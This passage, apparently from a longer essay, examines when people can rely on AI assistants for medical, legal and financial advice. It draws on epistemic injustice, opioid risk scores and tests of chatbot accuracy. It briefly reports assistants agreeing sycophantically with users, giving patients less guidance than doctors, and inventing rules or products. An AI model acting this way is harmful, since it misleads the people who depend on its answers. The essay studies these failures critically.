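This rule assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose the adviser also talks people out of 2% of correct answers, and each of these mistakes also costs £20,000. That reduces the benefit by £380 (0.95 × 0.02 × £20,000), to £420. The check is still worth buying, but it wouldn't be if the adviser overturned more than about 3.4% of correct answers. Even a low rate of false alarms is expensive because most of the answers are right.

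The same calculation shows how a free check can be worse than none. When Wang and colleagues tested a search for contrary evidence, it changed roughly 20% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. If the saver's check had those rates and she adopted every change, she would on average gain £200 from corrected mistakes and lose £760 from new ones. She should treat a changed answer as a reason to consult the adviser rather than act on it directly.

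Legal aid may be free for the tenant, but using it takes time and he may lose a day's wages. Even if he finds it hard to put a price on losing his home, almost any figure he could accept would justify an afternoon at a legal aid office. For the woman with the sudden headache, a slow check could cause the harm she wants to avoid.

### Unequal losses

She has to choose between two possible mistakes. If she stays at home and has a bleed, she could die. If she goes to hospital and has a migraine, she loses an evening. Let *p* be the chance of an emergency and *r* the number of times worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. She should go if *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as:

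*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a patient should seek care when the chance of an emergency is above one in eleven, the threshold in the triage example. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, to about 0.1%. In the same example, people told to stay at home still had about a 6% chance of an emergency with the first tool and about a 0.7% chance with the second. At a ratio of 100, a patient should ignore the first tool's reassurance but could accept the second's. At 1,000, she should seek care whichever tool she used.

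Even when the ratio is high because a missed emergency would be very bad, the formula doesn't require everyone to reject reassuring answers, which would fill hospitals with people who have ordinary headaches. This is because the chance of an emergency is very small for many symptoms, though not for the woman's kind of headache.

How much support an answer needs therefore depends on what it recommends. The woman can follow advice to go to hospital with very little evidence that it is reliable, because she loses little if it is wrong. She would need much stronger evidence to follow advice to wait. Similarly, the tenant can safely work to a five-day deadline even if the real one is ten days, but could miss a five-day deadline if the assistant says it is ten. The saver can keep her pension where it is for now and transfer it later, but she may be unable to reverse a transfer, so advice to transfer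 needs better support than advice to leave it.

### Whether high stakes change what one may believe

The woman might believe that she probably has a migraine and still go to hospital. This is consistent, because "probably" leaves open the possibility of a bleed. The case is less clear when someone believes an answer outright, and philosophers disagree about whether high stakes make such a belief less warranted or only change what the believer should do.

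Jason Stanley argues that knowledge depends on the stakes. In one of his examples, Hannah drives past a bank on a Friday afternoon and sees a long queue. She remembers it was open on a recent Saturday, so she considers coming back the next day. If nothing important depends on it, she knows the bank will be open. If she has an important bill to pay and almost no money in her account, Stanley thinks the same memory is no longer enough for knowledge.

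Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath support a similar conclusion by arguing that if someone knows something, they can rely on it in deciding what to do. With the bill due, Hannah can't rely on the bank being open without checking, so she doesn't know that it will be open. They make a parallel argument about justified belief.

Critics find it strange that a bill could destroy someone's knowledge without changing their evidence. Many reject the claim that knowing something is always enough to justify acting on it. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon knows which kidney she has to remove but should still check the patient's records before operating. On this view, the high stakes give her a duty to check but don't take away her knowledge. A defender of Fantl and McGrath could reply that the surgeon doesn't know until she has checked, but that is hard to reconcile with how people ordinarily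 talk about such cases.

Jäger sides with those who think practical interests affect knowledge, and suggests that whether a source counts as an authority may depend on what is at stake. He notes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on the answer. That is true, but critics of this view can accept it, because choosing whom to consult is an action.

The calculations above fit the critics' view slightly better, because the saver's chance of error is 5% whether she stands to lose £200 or £20,000, and only the value of a check changes. Both sides would still tell her to see the adviser. They also have little reason to disagree about when reliance is warranted, because relying on an answer means acting on it, and both accept that people need better grounds for acting when the stakes are high.

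The difference shows when people pass answers on. Suppose a law student asks an assistant, out of curiosity, how long tenants in the city have to respond to a notice, gets the right answer on good grounds, and mentions it to the tenant. If Stanley is right, the student may know the deadline while the tenant, with the same answer and grounds, does not. If the critics are right, the tenant may know it too but should still call the court before relying on it.

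## When the user's own account is discounted

An AI assistant knows about a tenant's rent or a woman's headache only what that person reports or what someone else has written about them. Its answer can be wrong because it gives the person's own account too little weight. If the tenant says he has paid March's rent, but the assistant, the court clerk and the landlord's agent all assume that people facing eviction usually owe money, his receipt may make no difference.

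Miranda Fricker calls wrongs of this kind epistemic injustice in her 2007 book of that name, and she distinguishes testimonial from hermeneutical injustice. (Elizabeth Fricker, the reductionist about testimony, is a different philosopher.)

### Disbelief and missing words

Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates it with Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, and officials repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead. Officials were also protecting their reputations, and someone can ignore an embarrassing complaint without being prejudiced against the person making it. But officials would probably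 have found it harder to ignore people with more money and influence.

Hermeneutical injustice means being unable to make one's experience understood because the shared concepts for it are missing or ignored. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, recounts two of Fricker's examples. Before medicine recognised postpartum depression, women who had it lacked a word for it, and many felt ashamed of failing as mothers. In Edmund White's autobiographical novel *A Boy's Own Story*, the concept of homosexuality exists, but what 1950s society means by it doesn't match what the narrator knows about himself. Fricker thinks hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator, since a concept can be missing without any one person being to blame.

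Illness makes both kinds more likely. A patient's word is often the main evidence of her pain, and she has to give it while tired or frightened. Pozzi cites the stereotype that women exaggerate pain, and adds that standard medical protocols can exclude whatever a patient can't put in measurable terms. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) worries about software that fails a woman who says only that she feels "just off".

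Poverty adds to the problem because its ordinary effects can look like signs of bad character. A person who pays in cash and travels a long way to a pharmacy may be poor and live far from town. People who expect disbelief may also say less, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. An assistant can't take into account symptoms that the user leaves out. Many users in Bean's study left out important ones, and someone whom doctors have repeatedly dismissed has a further reason to do so.

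### Opioid risk scores

Since the 1990s, authorities in the United States have kept databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Newer versions add an algorithm that scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi examines the dominant one, NarxCare, as it was in 2022. It shows what can happen when a system's output conflicts with a patient's own account, although NarxCare is not an AI assistant and patients never talk to it.

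Bamboo Health, the company behind NarxCare, does not disclose its data sources, so outsiders can't reproduce or validate the scores. Pozzi, drawing on legal research by Oliva, lists factors that raise them, including how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers and specialists she sees, how she pays, and whether she has a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. Many of these have innocent explanations, since rural patients travel further and seriously ill patients see more specialists. Women are more likely than men to report sexual abuse, so that factor gives them higher scores on average.

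Pozzi takes the case of Kathryn from an article in *Wired*. Kathryn had endometriosis and mostly controlled her severe abdominal pain with opioids. She went to hospital in pain and received opioids, but a couple of days later the hospital sent her home, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her. Kathryn had not known that she had a risk score, or that it was very high. She eventually worked out that it was probably high because her sick pets needed strong medicines. She still couldn't clear her record, and other doctors went on refusing her the drugs she needed.

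A score like this can outweigh a patient's word. The doctor sees a high number but not how the algorithm produced it. A doctor who prescribes anyway could be labelled an overprescriber and, in the worst case, lose their licence. If the patient denies misusing drugs, that is weak evidence, because someone who was misusing them would probably deny it too. Her explanation about the pets is much better evidence, since a vet could confirm it. But neither she nor her doctor can enter it into the system, so the next doctor sees the same score.

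Bamboo Health states that its scores should aid medical decisions and never be the sole reason for refusing a drug. Pozzi replies that practice differs, and quotes doctors from interviews published in 2014 and 2016. One kept the database secret from patients as much as possible, calling it "a cat and mouse thing". Another would leave the room, read the report, and return to tell a patient that she hadn't been very honest. The interviews show how a record can lead a doctor to interrogate a patient, but they aren't direct evidence about NarxCare's scores, because these doctors were describing the monitoring programmes' reports in general.

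Pozzi classifies Kathryn's case as hermeneutical injustice. The system in effect defines what a high risk of addiction means, and neither patients nor doctors can correct that definition. Pozzi calls this automated hermeneutical appropriation. The way success is measured makes the problem worse, because the system counts as effective if doctors write fewer prescriptions, whether or not patients are better off.

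This fits the day of Kathryn's discharge, when she had no way to understand what was happening to her. It fits less well afterwards, when she could explain the error in ordinary words but lacked someone who would believe her and had the power to act. Her later situation is closer to testimonial injustice. Her case doesn't show how common such errors are. Pozzi cites a review which found that doctors using these programmes refused or discharged considerably more patients, but some of those refusals may have prevented harm.

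### Four harms from generative AI

Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's two categories to systems that generate text and images. The last column of this table illustrates each harm with one of the three users, using invented details.

| Harm | Example from Kay and colleagues | What a user might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice: a model repeats prejudices from its training text | When asked to, ChatGPT repeated the false claim that grieving families of the Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" | The assistant assumes that the tenant must owe rent |
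| Manipulative testimonial injustice: people use a model to discredit others | Users of the forum 4chan circulated a guide to making white supremacist memes with Microsoft's image generator | The landlord uses an assistant to write a convincing but false history of complaints |
| Hermeneutical ignorance: a model lacks the background to interpret an experience | Midjourney, an image generator, gave Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors the same broad American smile | The woman describes her headache with an idiom from her first language, and the assistant takes it for something milder |
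| Access injustice: the information people get depends on who they are | GPT-3.5 gave a lower average death toll for an airstrike in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish | The tenant gets a vaguer answer in Spanish than he would in English |

The examples come from 2023 models, and some are more relevant to advice than others. ChatGPT's false claims about Parkland came from a test that asked for misinformation, so they show what the model would write on request but not whose accounts it would discount. The airstrike example is closer to the tenant's situation because a person could get the lower figure just by asking an honest question in their own language.

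### Whose words models credit

ChatGPT Health lets users upload their medical records, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. The assistant may therefore receive a user's own description alongside clinicians' notes about them. Several experiments offer evidence about which account a model is likely to give more weight.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts for a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* lists three sources for the false claims: 140 examples that doctors chose from online forums, real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation each, and invented cases. The models had to identify any incorrect medical information. They accepted about a third of the false claims overall. They accepted 46% of those in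 discharge notes and 9% of those in forum posts, according to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*.

Omar told Live Science that models have learned to associate clinical language with authority. That may be true, but the two percentages don't isolate the effect of wording. Live Science reports that the researchers put the same claims into both styles, but according to the description of the design, the two styles used separate sets of claims. Online rumours have often been publicly corrected, and a model may have seen those corrections in training, but an invented instruction to drink cold milk for bleeding in the oesophagus probably hasn't been. A single false line is also harder to notice in a long, otherwise accurate note.

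Accounts of the study's other results on authority also conflict. Live Science reports that models became more sceptical when a prompt cited a senior clinician's endorsement. In the description of the study's design, however, appeals to authority raised acceptance overall, while appeals to popularity lowered it to about one in eight.

Even a clean comparison would not have shown that models treat patients unfairly, because the forum claims were false and doubting them was correct. To show unfairness, a study would need to find that models are less likely to accept a true report when a patient writes it than when a doctor does. IatroBench came closer, because it held the clinical facts constant and found that models gave physicians fuller guidance than patients. A user who writes like a doctor could therefore get a fuller answer, but if Omar is right about clinical language, the assistant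 could also be less likely to catch a mistake in what she wrote.

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested the effect of labels (described in Alexander 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They took emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They then asked several models which patient to see first. Given neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who later got worse much more often than chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. In total they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

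Describing one patient as a heavy user of the emergency department counted against that patient in every model and dataset, and switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates found, and the rates varied a lot by model.

Frequent visits may be real information. If people who come often are less likely to be seriously ill on a given day, a model could be right to take this into account and still be wrong about some of them. But a patient's place in the queue shouldn't depend on whether a clinician chose a stigmatising phrase or a neutral one. The researchers compared stigmatising and neutral descriptions of the same idea, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the neutral phrase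 in one pair mentioned several chronic conditions, which might itself suggest that the patient is ill.

Other researchers report similar effects. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews models' decisions. They note that clinicians often use such language inadvertently and that it skews human decisions too. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) varied the cues in 30 invented referrals without changing the clinical facts, and the models' decisions changed.

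The evidence on race is less consistent. Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding a patient's race, language or insurance status. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested triage models for bias by sex and race, and its title suggests a much bleaker conclusion. The studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right.

### Can a machine wrong a speaker?

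Fricker's testimonial injustice requires prejudice. A language model has no contempt for people who visit hospital often, so one could say that a model that discounts a patient's account has only made an error.

The objection has less force against hermeneutical injustice, which Fricker already says can occur without a perpetrator. For testimonial injustice, one reply is that the prejudice belongs to people whose writing the model relies on. A clinician who writes "poor historian" in a record means that the patient gives an unreliable account of their illness. Staff copy such terms from note to note, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes, and later readers take them for fact. A model that lowers the patient's priority because of the term passes on the clinician's judgement, just as a person can spread a slander without believing it.

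Another reply attributes the injustice to the institutions that give the output its authority. Kay and colleagues hold that in the algorithmic case, a speaker suffers testimonial injustice only if people give the algorithm more credibility than it deserves. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts and asks for urgent help. A model predicts that the patient's need is low, partly because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the department refers the patient to outpatient care. The department has wronged the patient by letting the prediction replace a clinical evaluation, whether or not a model can wrong anyone.

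This reply fits Kathryn's case well, since her doctor risked losing their licence by ignoring the score. It also explains why better listening isn't enough. Fricker hopes that attentive listeners can partly compensate for hermeneutical injustice, but Pozzi points out that a sympathetic doctor who can't see or correct the score can do little to help.

The reply works less well for the woman at home. No institution makes her obey the assistant. If it overlooks what she typed about the sudden onset, this may be a dangerous error without being an injustice. The case changes if the assistant makes that error more often for people who write in her dialect, and the company knows this and sells it to them anyway. Then the company has decided whose reports are worth getting right. (Whether anyone is liable for the result is a separate matter.)

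### When professionals do the dismissing

Hospital staff gave patients' accounts too little weight long before hospitals had language models. Basu describes an audit of 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments, which compared the urgency that staff assigned with the care each patient turned out to need. Staff rated 176,131 visits (3.3%) as less urgent than they were. They under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients. Because under-triage was rare, this is a gap of only around half a percentage point, but across so many visits it affected many people. Staff also under-triaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than those who had not, though those patients' records should have been a warning.

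AI can help with some of this. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses using an AI triage tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care. In another study, an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers gave the model medical profiles and patient histories, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with a frightened person's own description. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models for* reports that a small model, after extra training, recognised stigmatising intensive-care notes with about 97% accuracy. A hospital could use such a tool to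 help remove stigmatising language from a record before anyone relies on it.

An assistant may help most by giving people a name for what might be wrong. A woman with years of pelvic pain, whose doctors have told her it is stress, can describe it to an assistant at length without interruption. If the assistant mentions endometriosis, she can raise it with a doctor and ask for tests. Santoso's mother may have benefited similarly, since her family had put her loss of vision down to fatigue.

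An assistant can help by supplying a concept only if people have already written about it. If one had existed before medicine recognised postpartum depression, it would probably have repeated the prevailing view that women with the condition were failing as mothers. Sycophancy also makes it hard to tell whether an assistant is giving a patient's account the weight it deserves or simply agreeing with her. Agreement may be a relief to a patient whom three doctors have dismissed, but she needs to know whether the doctors were wrong.

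Someone who can't afford a professional may have only a search engine, or nothing, as an alternative to the assistant. The assistant is worth having if it does better than either, even if a lawyer would do better still. But getting a hearing doesn't necessarily help. More people now file in federal courts without a lawyer, and their results have barely changed.

### Who can afford to check

Suppose two people get the same advice from an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, and only one of them can afford an adviser who catches 80% of its mistakes. That person has a 1% chance of acting on a mistake, while the poorer user has a 5% chance. Testing the assistant wouldn't reveal this difference, because its error rate is the same for both.

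The rule for deciding when a check is worth its price makes this worse. Under that rule, a saver who could lose £20,000 should pay the £150 adviser, but one who could lose only £3,000 should not. The rule compares only sums of money, and £3,000 may be everything the second saver has. She may be unable to afford the fee, and even if she can, the rule is against paying it. A fixed fee therefore discourages checking among the people for whom a small loss is most serious.

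The users who most need a correct answer are often the least able to check it, and money is not the only reason. Someone with a nurse in the family can check a medical answer with a phone call. Professionals can judge more of an answer for themselves and may also get a fuller one. Kay and colleagues note that the quality of language models varies across languages and that developers have given many languages low priority. Speakers of those languages may get worse answers and find fewer independent sources to check them against.

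Whether this is an injustice depends on what causes it. Dependence alone can't be an injustice if Hardwig is right that everyone in a complex culture relies on experts they can't assess. A cardiologist facing eviction knows no more housing law than the tenant. Unequal ability to check answers usually doesn't fit Fricker's definitions either, since the poorer saver can be unable to pay for a check without anyone disbelieving or misunderstanding her. It looks more like an unfair distribution of a useful good, like unequal access to lawyers. An assistant can even reduce that unfairness if the people it helps had nobody to ask before.

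The stronger complaint is against institutions that make the dependence worse. If a housing office closes its advice desk because tenants can ask a chatbot, tenants who can't afford a lawyer lose their only independent check, while those who can afford one lose little. If a company gives doctors fuller safety information than it gives patients with the same problem, it adds to the patients' disadvantage when it could have reduced it. Both are choices that the institution can be asked to justify.

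### Testing whether a correction counts

Users who suspect that an assistant is giving their account too little weight should first check whether they can correct the record. The tenant can reread what he typed for slips, such as writing that he is behind on rent when he meant that the landlord claims he is. A mistake in a medical file is harder to find and may already have spread to other notes. The patient can ask to see the file before uploading it to an assistant, and say in her message which entries are wrong and why. Kathryn knew the likely error but failed at this step because she had no way to remove it.

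The correction should also change the answer when it matters. To test this, the tenant can copy the triage experiment and ask the same question in two new conversations, once with the receipt and once without. Even a changed verdict is only weak evidence that the assistant weighed the receipt, because it may just be deferring to him or varying at random. As a comparison, he can add an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the door. If that changes the verdict too, he can't conclude much from either change. Karnatak and colleagues include resistance to epistemic injustice among their conditions for trustworthy systems. They also want users to be able to see which assumptions shaped an answer, so that users know what to correct.

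Finally, someone must be able to overrule the system in practice. Kathryn's doctor could overrule it in theory, but doing so could have ended a career. A patient or tenant can ask who has the authority to decide differently, whether that person will listen to the explanation before looking at the score, and when they last overruled one. If the woman with the headache reaches an emergency department that uses a triage tool, she should tell the nurse that the pain peaked within a minute and ask them to write that in the notes. If the tool still ranks her as able to wait, she should ask for a doctor to review the decision and repeat how fast the pain came on.

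## Asking who profits from the advice and who answers for its errors

A saver who asks whether to move her pension might still not know after twenty years whether the advice was good. She can find out much sooner how her adviser earns money and what happens to the adviser if the advice was careless. These facts also matter in medicine and law, but they matter most in investment, where even a long run of good results is weak evidence of good advice.

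### A hundred years of results

Suppose an adviser's choices beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. That means that in about one year in three, the result is more than 10 points above or below the average. Suppose also that one year's luck has no effect on the next. (These figures are invented, and 2 points a year would be an excellent record.)

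If a client averages the results over *n* years, luck still moves that average by a typical amount of 10/√n, called the standard error. By a common convention, a lead counts as more than luck once it is twice the standard error:

2 = 2 × 10/√n, so √n = 10 and n = 100

The client would need 100 years of results. Even then, the adviser would have only an even chance of passing the test, because luck would leave the average below 2 points half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 years of results.

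After twenty years, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so roughly 19% of advisers with no skill would be ahead by 2 points a year or more. The skilled adviser is about 1.5 times as likely as an unskilled one to have a lead of exactly 2 points. If one adviser in ten is this good, a twenty-year record with that lead raises the chance that the saver has found one from 10% to just 14%.

If an AI assistant recommends one fund to a million users, they all get that fund's result, so advising more people still provides only one observation per year.

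Savers can read a charge in advance, so it is much easier to judge than the skill that is supposed to justify it, which may not exist. Over twenty years, £100,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about £265,000. If a yearly charge cuts the growth to 3%, it becomes about £181,000.

She therefore has to judge the advice by what she can see when she gets it, such as whether the adviser asked about her health and other income, and whether the adviser would earn more if she moved the money. Professional duties exist partly to make advisers handle such matters properly, because clients can't reliably tell from the results which advisers haven't.

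### Tests of financial answers

Not all financial advice is a forecast. Testers can check whether an assistant gets tax rules and deadlines right, and several have done so.

Saturn, a British company that makes tools for financial advisers, commissioned one of the largest recent tests in July 2026. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares research for advisers) asked 18 AI models 121 questions, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning a qualified adviser would consider essential. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* gives results for individual models.

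| Answers | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 43% |
| Simple questions | 54% |
| Complex, multi-step questions | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | about 51% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5) | 61% |
| Best model, complex questions | 33% |

The headline of Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, overstates the reported 57% failure rate, because answers that were true but incomplete also failed. Some omissions were serious. A free model told a tenant to pay off the debts with the highest interest rates first, without mentioning that unpaid rent can have worse consequences than a credit card balance, including the loss of his home. Other answers were false. One model invented a rule that student loan repayments stop when a graduate leaves the UK for good, and another gave pension advice that could have led to a tax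 charge of up to £17,500.

Saturn has an interest in these results because its customers are advice firms, which benefit if people distrust free chatbots. It reports having more than 650 of these customers in *The State of AI in Advice*. Because the marking was strict, the 43% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often human advisers would pass. Many advisers might leave out a required warning when answering a short question.

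Which?, a British consumer organisation, also tested chatbots in 2026. It put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five tools and marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria. Gemini scored highest on accuracy, with 67% of the marks, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, with 58%. These are average marks, so they don't mean that a third or more of the answers were false. But ChatGPT recommended a savings product that doesn't exist, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three tools gave information irrelevant to British customers.

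Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, which is fair. OpenAI said it got different results in its own tests with web search switched on. Which? isn't a neutral judge either, since it sells a money-advice membership and presented the test as a contest between chatbots and its own journalists.

In an earlier test, described in *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000. Which? reported that ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. A user who starts with a false belief like this can get a fluent answer that builds on it.

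### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, got much better results by asking a different question. They wanted to know what would happen to people who followed an assistant's advice all their lives. Nobody can run that experiment, so they simulated it:

1. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing.
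2. They created simulated people whose pay, jobs and investments changed from year to year in line with US data.
3. For each simulated person at each age, they picked a request from someone in similar circumstances, put in the simulated person's details and sent it to GPT-5.2.
4. They had the model turn its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest, applied those amounts, and moved on to the next year.

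They then compared the results with what the respondents were doing and with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and spend over a lifetime. Judging the advice against a theory instead of one person's returns avoids the problem of luck, but the results are only as good as the theory.

The advice would have moved most respondents closer to what the theory recommends. Nearly everyone over 30 would have built up substantial savings, and more than 99% would have invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. The advice was worse at handling change. People who followed it would have cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and would have spent too little in retirement.

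The researchers' detailed requests improved the advice on spending and saving, but people don't write like that. Vereckey gives a typical request in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" Requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to almost $100,000 less wealth at age 60 than requests from those who had, a gap of about 6%.

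These results are compatible with Saturn's, since models tend to do better on widely discussed topics, such as the basics of saving, than on obscure ones, such as British pension tax rules. The answer to the saver's question depends on both. If a model habitually recommends diversified stock funds, its advice would suit many 30-year-olds with no investments, but it could be bad for someone who would have to give up a guaranteed income to follow it.

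### Interests that could bend an answer

Human financial advisers don't set a high standard. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research on their high costs, conflicts of interest and misconduct. In one of these studies, by Mullainathan and colleagues, people posing as clients visited advisers, who often encouraged them to move into funds with higher fees. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-Side and Supply-Side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, argue that many constraints besides conflicts of interest affect the quality of advice. Some advisers, for instance, believe in bad investments and buy them for themselves.

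The audits above document one case of advertising in an AI assistant. When Which? asked Copilot for tips on selling a home quickly, Copilot showed a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash, often for less than the market price. The user could see that the link was paid for, and the case doesn't show that advertisers influenced the text of the answer.

The products that assistants recommend are harder to interpret. Vereckey reports that the fund company Vanguard appeared in 6% of the answers in Choukhmane's study, although fewer than 0.4% of the requests mentioned it. Nobody has alleged that Vanguard paid for this. Personal finance writers often recommend the cheap diversified funds Vanguard is known for, so a model would probably learn to recommend them from its training text. But if a company did pay to appear in 6% of answers, each answer would look just as reasonable. A user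 who sees one recommendation can't detect such a bias, and the fund's later results would be far too noisy to reveal it. Testers can detect it by counting product names across thousands of answers, but they still wouldn't know the cause.

Other conflicts are still hypothetical. In *The Mills Review*, a report commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expects that assistants' business models could come to include referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing of customers. An assistant that earned a fee whenever someone opened an investment account would have the same conflict as an adviser on commission.

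Companies also want people to keep using their assistants, which could favor assistants that agree with their users. Choukhmane and colleagues had worried that models would reinforce people's existing habits, and were reassured to find that the advice mostly moved people away from them. But their simulation sent each request separately, with no follow-up. The saver may already want to move her money and may argue with an assistant that advises against it. The study didn't test whether the assistant would then change its advice.

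### What a professional owes a client

Licensed professionals have conflicts of interest too, but their duties limit the damage. Those duties vary by country, and this table gives a simplified picture for the UK, where the saver lives.

| | Financial adviser | Doctor | Lawyer (solicitor) | Provider of a general AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to practise | FCA authorisation for the firm | Registration and a licence | Admission and a practising certificate | No professional licence |
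| Main duty | Recommend only what suits the client | Take reasonable care and get informed consent | Act in the client's best interests and avoid conflicts | Follow general consumer and data law |
| After a mistake | Complaint to an ombudsman, who can award compensation | Negligence claim, and possible loss of licence | Complaint or negligence claim, and possible loss of the right to practise | Limited or no formal redress for financial advice |

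Professionals in private practice also generally need insurance or an equivalent indemnity, so that a client who wins a claim can collect the money. If the saver's pension is worth more than £30,000, UK law normally requires her to take advice from an authorised adviser before she gives up its guaranteed income. She doesn't have to follow that advice, but she gets it from someone who owes her a duty before she acts on the assistant's answer and makes a transfer she can't reverse.

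These duties apply to advisers even when nobody can prove that their advice lost money. As early as the week after a recommendation, an ombudsman can ask whether the adviser considered the saver's health and her need for a steady income. If the adviser didn't consider these, a lucky rise in the market doesn't make the recommendation suitable. On the assurance view of testimony, an adviser also takes responsibility for the advice, though the practical value of this depends on whether the client can enforce it.

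### Assistants outside the rules

UK financial regulation applies to activities, such as recommending an investment to a particular person. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told members of parliament on 13 October 2026 that tools giving general information currently fall outside regulation. He thought the boundary might eventually need to move, but said the FCA wasn't yet asking for new powers.

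General information and personal recommendations are hard to keep separate in a conversation. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about salary and deposit before answering. Those questions made their answers more useful, but also more like personal advice. A company that wants to stay outside the rules has a reason to keep its answers generic, even when a few more questions would make them better. In his July report, Mills recommended that the FCA review how general-purpose assistants fit the current boundary, and that it do so within three to six months.

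Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, with limited awareness that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from such a tool. The FCA has called on AI companies to provide clear and consistent disclaimers. These would help people who wrongly think they are protected, but users would still bear any losses.

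The position is different if a regulated firm provides the assistant. Mills holds that firms remain accountable for outcomes even when they don't fully control a model's behaviour. So if the saver's pension company used the same model in its own chatbot and it gave her the same wrong answer about her scheme, she would have someone to complain to. That is a good reason to ask the company directly, even if its chatbot is less pleasant to use.

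In medicine, some lawmakers have started by regulating how AI assistants present themselves. California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, prohibits companies from using wording in an AI system that falsely implies the system has a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. This removes a misleading reason to trust an answer, but an assistant that complies can still tell the woman with the headache to wait until morning. The lawsuit over delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism raises the separate question of who pays when such an answer causes harm.

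Courts applied licensing rules to legal software long before chatbots. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a federal court in Texas held that Parsons was practising law without a licence by selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. The state legislature quickly exempted such products if they clearly stated that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. People could still buy a cheap product as long as it carried a disclaimer, much like the one the FCA now wants from AI companies. But a disclaimer is easier to forget when a chatbot can discuss the tenant's own notice with him for an hour.

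### Dependence without anyone to trust

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that accountability matters even where everyone involved is an expert. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from Hardwig's point that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. They therefore have to trust those colleagues to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable judgements about which risks of error to take. It makes sense to trust someone in this way only if they can take responsibility for what they do.

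Scientists also rely on instruments they don't understand. Koskinen thinks this is acceptable because someone else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it, so relying on the instrument is a way of trusting that person. This arrangement fails with many AI systems because they are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls "essentially opaque", meaning that human beings can't know everything relevant to how the system reached its result. Even the developers don't fully understand the system, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.

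One response is that good test results are enough. Koskinen accepts that this describes how scientists use AI, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Another response is that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen replies that a scientist has to give a public justification for a claim, and that colleagues rely on this justification, which they can examine, rather than on what went on in the scientist's head. An opaque system may be unable to give one.

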